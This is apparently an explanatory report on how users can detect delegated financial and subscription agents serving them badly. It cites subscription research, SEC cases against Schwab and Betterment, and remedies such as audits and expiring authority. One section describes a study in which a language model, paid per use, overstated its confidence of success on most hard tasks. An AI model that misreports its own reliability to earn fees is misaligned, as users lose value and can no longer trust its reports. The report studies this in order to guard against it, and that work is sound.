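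| Typical yearly difference from the benchmark | Years to see a 0.5% shortfall | Years to see a 1% shortfall | Years to see a 2% shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 400 | 100 | 25 |
| 2% | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| 1% | 16 | 4 | 1 |

These figures are optimistic, because after that many years the investor has only about an even chance of seeing a gap as large as two standard errors. Luck may hide part of it. For a chance of about five in six, she needs 225 years instead of 100, or nine instead of four. Checking every month doesn't help, because each month adds only a twelfth of the yearly shortfall, along with its own random variation.

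The shortfall can be large by then. Over 30 years, £8,000 grows to about £34,600 at 5% a year but only about £25,900 at 4%.

Savings accounts are far easier to check than investments, which a saver could look at every week for decades without knowing whether her agent had served her badly. Banks publish their savings rates, so if one easy-access account pays 3.8% and an equivalent one pays 4%, she can find the gap on the first day by comparing them. She could catch her agent's £16 mistake in a few minutes if she thought to look.

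### Subscriptions that end with the card

People often don't check whether they are being served badly, even when the cost is on their bank statement. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses records from a large payment card network to study what happens to subscriptions to ten popular US services when a customer's card is replaced because it expired or was lost. The customer usually has to give the company new card details, so a subscription that would have continued if she did nothing will end unless she provides them.

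The share of the original subscribers who were still paying fell by about 2 percentage points in an ordinary month, and by about 8 points a month around the time of a card replacement. The pattern was similar whether the new card came 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. People used the new card almost as much as the old one, so most probably hadn't just moved their subscriptions to another card.

Einav and colleagues explain the drop with two models. In the first, subscribers cancel an unwanted service as soon as they think about it, but only some of them think about it in a typical month. That share is estimated at 18% on average across the ten services, so a subscriber thinks about whether to keep a service roughly once every five or six months. For one service the share was 4.5%, or about once every 22 months. Inattention raised the companies' revenue by 87% on average, compared with what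 they would have earned if every subscriber had paid attention every month.

In the second model, people are always attentive but dislike the effort of cancelling or renewing. This model fits the data about as well as the first for half of the services and implies extra revenue of 120%. The card records can't show which explanation is right. Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more and cite a survey in which nearly 90% of consumers underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions.

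Some people who lapsed may have wanted to keep the service but never got round to entering their new details, so the drop isn't a count of unwanted subscriptions. The models also take the people who signed up as given, and some might not have joined if they had expected to forget.

A subscriber can tell that an agent is serving her badly much more easily than the saver can. She knows whether she still watches a streaming service, and the charge appears on her statement with a name and an amount. No statement shows the £16 that the saver's agent fails to earn.

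### Two robo-advisers

Robo-advisers, which invest people's money automatically, have already cost clients money in ways that were hard to see. In the largest case, a robo-adviser run by Charles Schwab, a US brokerage, charged no advisory fee but kept between 6% and 29.4% of clients' money in cash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022).

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab told clients from 2015 to 2018 that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash they held. Schwab's own analysis showed that holding that much cash would lower clients' returns under most market conditions without reducing their risk. Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between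 the interest it received and the interest it paid clients. It agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

Suppose a client had $50,000 with Schwab, including $7,500 in cash. If the cash earned 1% and her other investments earned 6%, holding the cash cost her $375 a year, or 0.75% of her money. If her returns typically differed from her benchmark's by 5 percentage points a year, she would need about 178 years of results to tell that loss from chance. In a year when her other investments fell by 10%, the same cash would have saved her $825, and she might have been glad to have it.

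Charles Schwab's *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures* (2022) defends the arrangement by describing cash as a key part of any sound investment strategy and saying that clients could avoid an advisory fee by letting the firm hold some of their money in cash. Many clients might have accepted that exchange, but the client with $50,000 could judge it only if she knew that the "free" advice was costing her $375 a year.

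Betterment, another US robo-adviser, weakened its service without telling clients. It offered to scan their accounts every day for investments that had fallen in value, sell them to reduce clients' tax bills, and buy similar ones. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023), the company cut the scans to every other day in January 2016 because of limits on how much it could trade. It kept promising daily scans in some of its marketing until April 2019. About 25,000 clients lost roughly $1.9 million in potential tax benefits, an average of about $76 each over more than three years.

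Betterment emailed clients whenever it made a trade, and told them that it worked for them "every day". The emails were probably reassuring, but they listed only completed trades, so clients couldn't see the ones that a scan on the missing day would have triggered. The saver's list of completed transfers also leaves out those that could have been made but weren't.

Two coding errors at Betterment switched off the tax service in about 760 accounts whose owners had switched it on. A client's question led Betterment to one error after more than two and a half years, and an outside investment adviser's question led it to the other after nearly three. At least 700 accounts lost a total of about $1.1 million, an average of up to about $1,600 each. People may well notice a service that never does anything, especially when it costs them that much, but a service that does slightly less than before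 is much harder to spot. Betterment settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### An agent that vouches for itself

The saver could ask the agent how sure it is that it has found the best account. She might check its work if it answered "60%", but probably not if it answered "95%". The answer is useful only if the agent has no reason to exaggerate.

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model an agent that earns a fee whenever someone uses it, which gives it a reason to overstate its chance of success. A user can do a task herself, which takes effort but always works, or pay the agent to try. The fee is a smaller burden than the effort, but the agent may fail. The agent knows whether its chance of success is 85% or 15%, but it can report either figure. The user finds out whether the agent can do the task only if she lets it try.

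They prove that the agent won't always be honest in this game. If users believed every report was honest, they would blame failures on bad luck. An agent could then claim an 85% chance of success on a hard task, collect its fee, fail, and keep its reputation. Some users would eventually learn to distrust it, but until then it would lose nothing by exaggerating.

The team then put a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in the agent's position. The model had information about which tasks it would probably fail, but still reported high confidence on 56% of them. It correctly reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks.

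A user can't fully protect herself by being sceptical. Suppose a finished task is worth $100 to her, doing it herself takes $50 worth of effort, and the agent charges $10. Half of the tasks are hard for the agent. With an honest agent, she would delegate the easy tasks, do the hard ones herself, and gain an average of $62.50 per task. With an agent that exaggerates as often as the language model did, her choices look like this:

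| What the user does | Average gain per task |
| --- | --- |
| Delegates when an honest agent claims high confidence | $62.50 |
| Delegates when the exaggerating agent claims high confidence | about $49.70 |
| Ignores the agent and does everything herself | $50 |

If she believes the exaggerating agent, she does slightly worse than with no agent. If she stops believing it, she avoids the failures but also gives up the easy tasks it would have done well. She can't tell which tasks those are, because the agent makes the same claim about them as about many hard ones. Across the situations they studied, Arghal and colleagues estimate that the exaggeration eliminated 68% of what a trusting user stood to gain from delegating. Even for a user who knew exactly how the agent exaggerated, 71% of that loss was unrecoverable.

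The experiment doesn't show that commercial agents behave this way. It tested one model with simulated users, and the instructions told the model to maximise its fee and said its report didn't have to match the truth. But the model also exaggerated on real maths questions, where it had to estimate its own chances of being right. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time without the fee and 74% of the time with it.

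A financial agent might exaggerate for longer before anyone notices than an agent that answers maths questions. People can find out whether a maths answer was right, but a saver may never learn whether a better account existed.

### Forgetting what a good rate looks like

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) warned about several of these problems in *Agentic AI and consumers* (March 2026), including the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant". The CMA thinks personalisation could make steering less visible. For instance, if an agent recommends a different account to each user, two friends with different accounts have no reason to suspect that either recommendation is bad.

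The CMA also warns that people who delegate for a long time may become less able to detect errors, or to notice that an agent's choices no longer match their preferences. For example, a saver who knows today that 4% is a good rate might think 3% is fine after leaving the choice to an agent for five years.

This is plausible, but the CMA offers no measurements, and some people have little skill to lose. The saver, for example, had kept her money at 1% for years before she had an agent. People who used to compare accounts every year are the most likely to lose an ability, and they were getting good rates without help. Looking up a rate is also much easier than relearning how to judge an investment strategy. The CMA suggests designing agents with clear limits, prompts and ways to override them, so that users stay involved.

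### What each remedy could detect

Four remedies could help people notice a problem sooner, though none would catch everything: reports that compare the agent with a benchmark, a second agent that checks the first, outside audits, and authority that expires unless the user renews it.

| Remedy | The user's needs change | The agent gets weaker | The provider's interests enter | Other firms steer the agent |
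| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark report | No | Yes, if the benchmark is close | Yes, if the provider doesn't choose the benchmark | Yes, if the benchmark is close |
| Independent second agent | Only if it asks her | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the same pages sway it |
| Outside audit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it tests such pages |
| Authority that expires | Yes, if the renewal asks about them | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself |

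For savings, a benchmark report could be short: "You earned 3.8%. The best account that fits your instructions paid 4%. The difference was £16." The comparison should include only accounts that fit the saver's instructions, because the saver may have ruled out the bank that paid the most. But this limit could also let the provider choose a comparison that makes it look good. A robo-adviser that keeps 15% of clients' money in cash could compare itself with a fund that does the same, and the report wouldn't show what holding cash cost those clients. Someone other than the provider should therefore set the rules for the comparison.

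For investments, it takes years to detect a 1% shortfall, even against a closely matched benchmark. The comparison can also make a good agent look bad, because at any one check about one good agent in 40 will trail its benchmark by two standard errors through bad luck alone. A report would be more useful if it listed costs that don't depend on luck, such as fees, commissions and interest lost on cash. Schwab's client could have learned of the loss from a line that read "Cash cost you $375 this year", instead of waiting 178 years for it to show up in returns.

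A second agent with read-only access could check the first one's choices. Betterment's history suggests that an independent check can work, at least for the people who have one. An outside adviser who looked after clients' accounts on Betterment's system asked why the tax service was doing so little in them. Betterment later credited those clients with about $9,000 for one of the problems, but didn't compensate other people with the same problem. Users who can't afford a second agent, or don't think of getting one, would depend on the provider to fix mistakes for everybody.

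The second agent's provider may also want her business, so it has a reason to find fault with the first agent and to sound confident. She can protect herself by ignoring general claims and asking for the name and rate of a better account, which she can look up. The two agents should also run on different models, or they may make the same mistakes and agree with each other. The review by Mills recommends a public-interest AI service to improve people's financial capability. It could perhaps offer a second opinion without selling anything.

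Auditors can examine an agent's decisions directly, which avoids most of the luck that makes an individual's results hard to interpret. Suppose commission leads an agent to choose a worse account in one decision out of 20. A saver who moves her money about twice a year would encounter this about once in ten years. An auditor who tested the agent on 100 invented savers would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one case. The auditor could then remove the commission, repeat the test with the same savers, and see whether the choices changed.

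But audits are slow. Schwab settled more than seven years after its cash policy began, and Betterment also took more than seven years to settle after it cut its scans. Auditors also need records, and Betterment couldn't show the SEC which clients had switched on the tax service during part of the period. The CMA recommends strong audit logs for agents that manage people's finances. Mills wants the FCA to build its own AI tools for spotting harm across many firms. These tools could shorten the delay if providers have to share their data.

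Expiry makes the user look at the agent but doesn't tell her how well it has done. In the subscription study's simulations, by Einav and colleagues, making subscribers choose again every six months removed 45% of the extra revenue that companies earned from inattention, or 48% in the model based on effort. Expiry would similarly help people who had forgotten about an agent or no longer needed one. But a user whose agent had become slightly worse would probably renew it, since she would have no sign of a problem.

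Expiry is still the best remedy for changes in the user's life, which auditors and benchmarks cannot detect. If a renewal page asks the saver whether she might need her money within a year, she can tell the agent that she has lost her job. The same page could show her the benchmark report.

It also matters who makes the authority expire. A subscription company doesn't want to interrupt its customers' payments, and in the study, the banks that issued the cards interrupted them. The saver's bank could likewise stop accepting her agent's instructions after a year unless she renewed the agent's permission. The agent's provider then couldn't skip the renewal request or hide it in a menu. But a bank that was losing her deposits to rivals would gain from making the renewal tedious.
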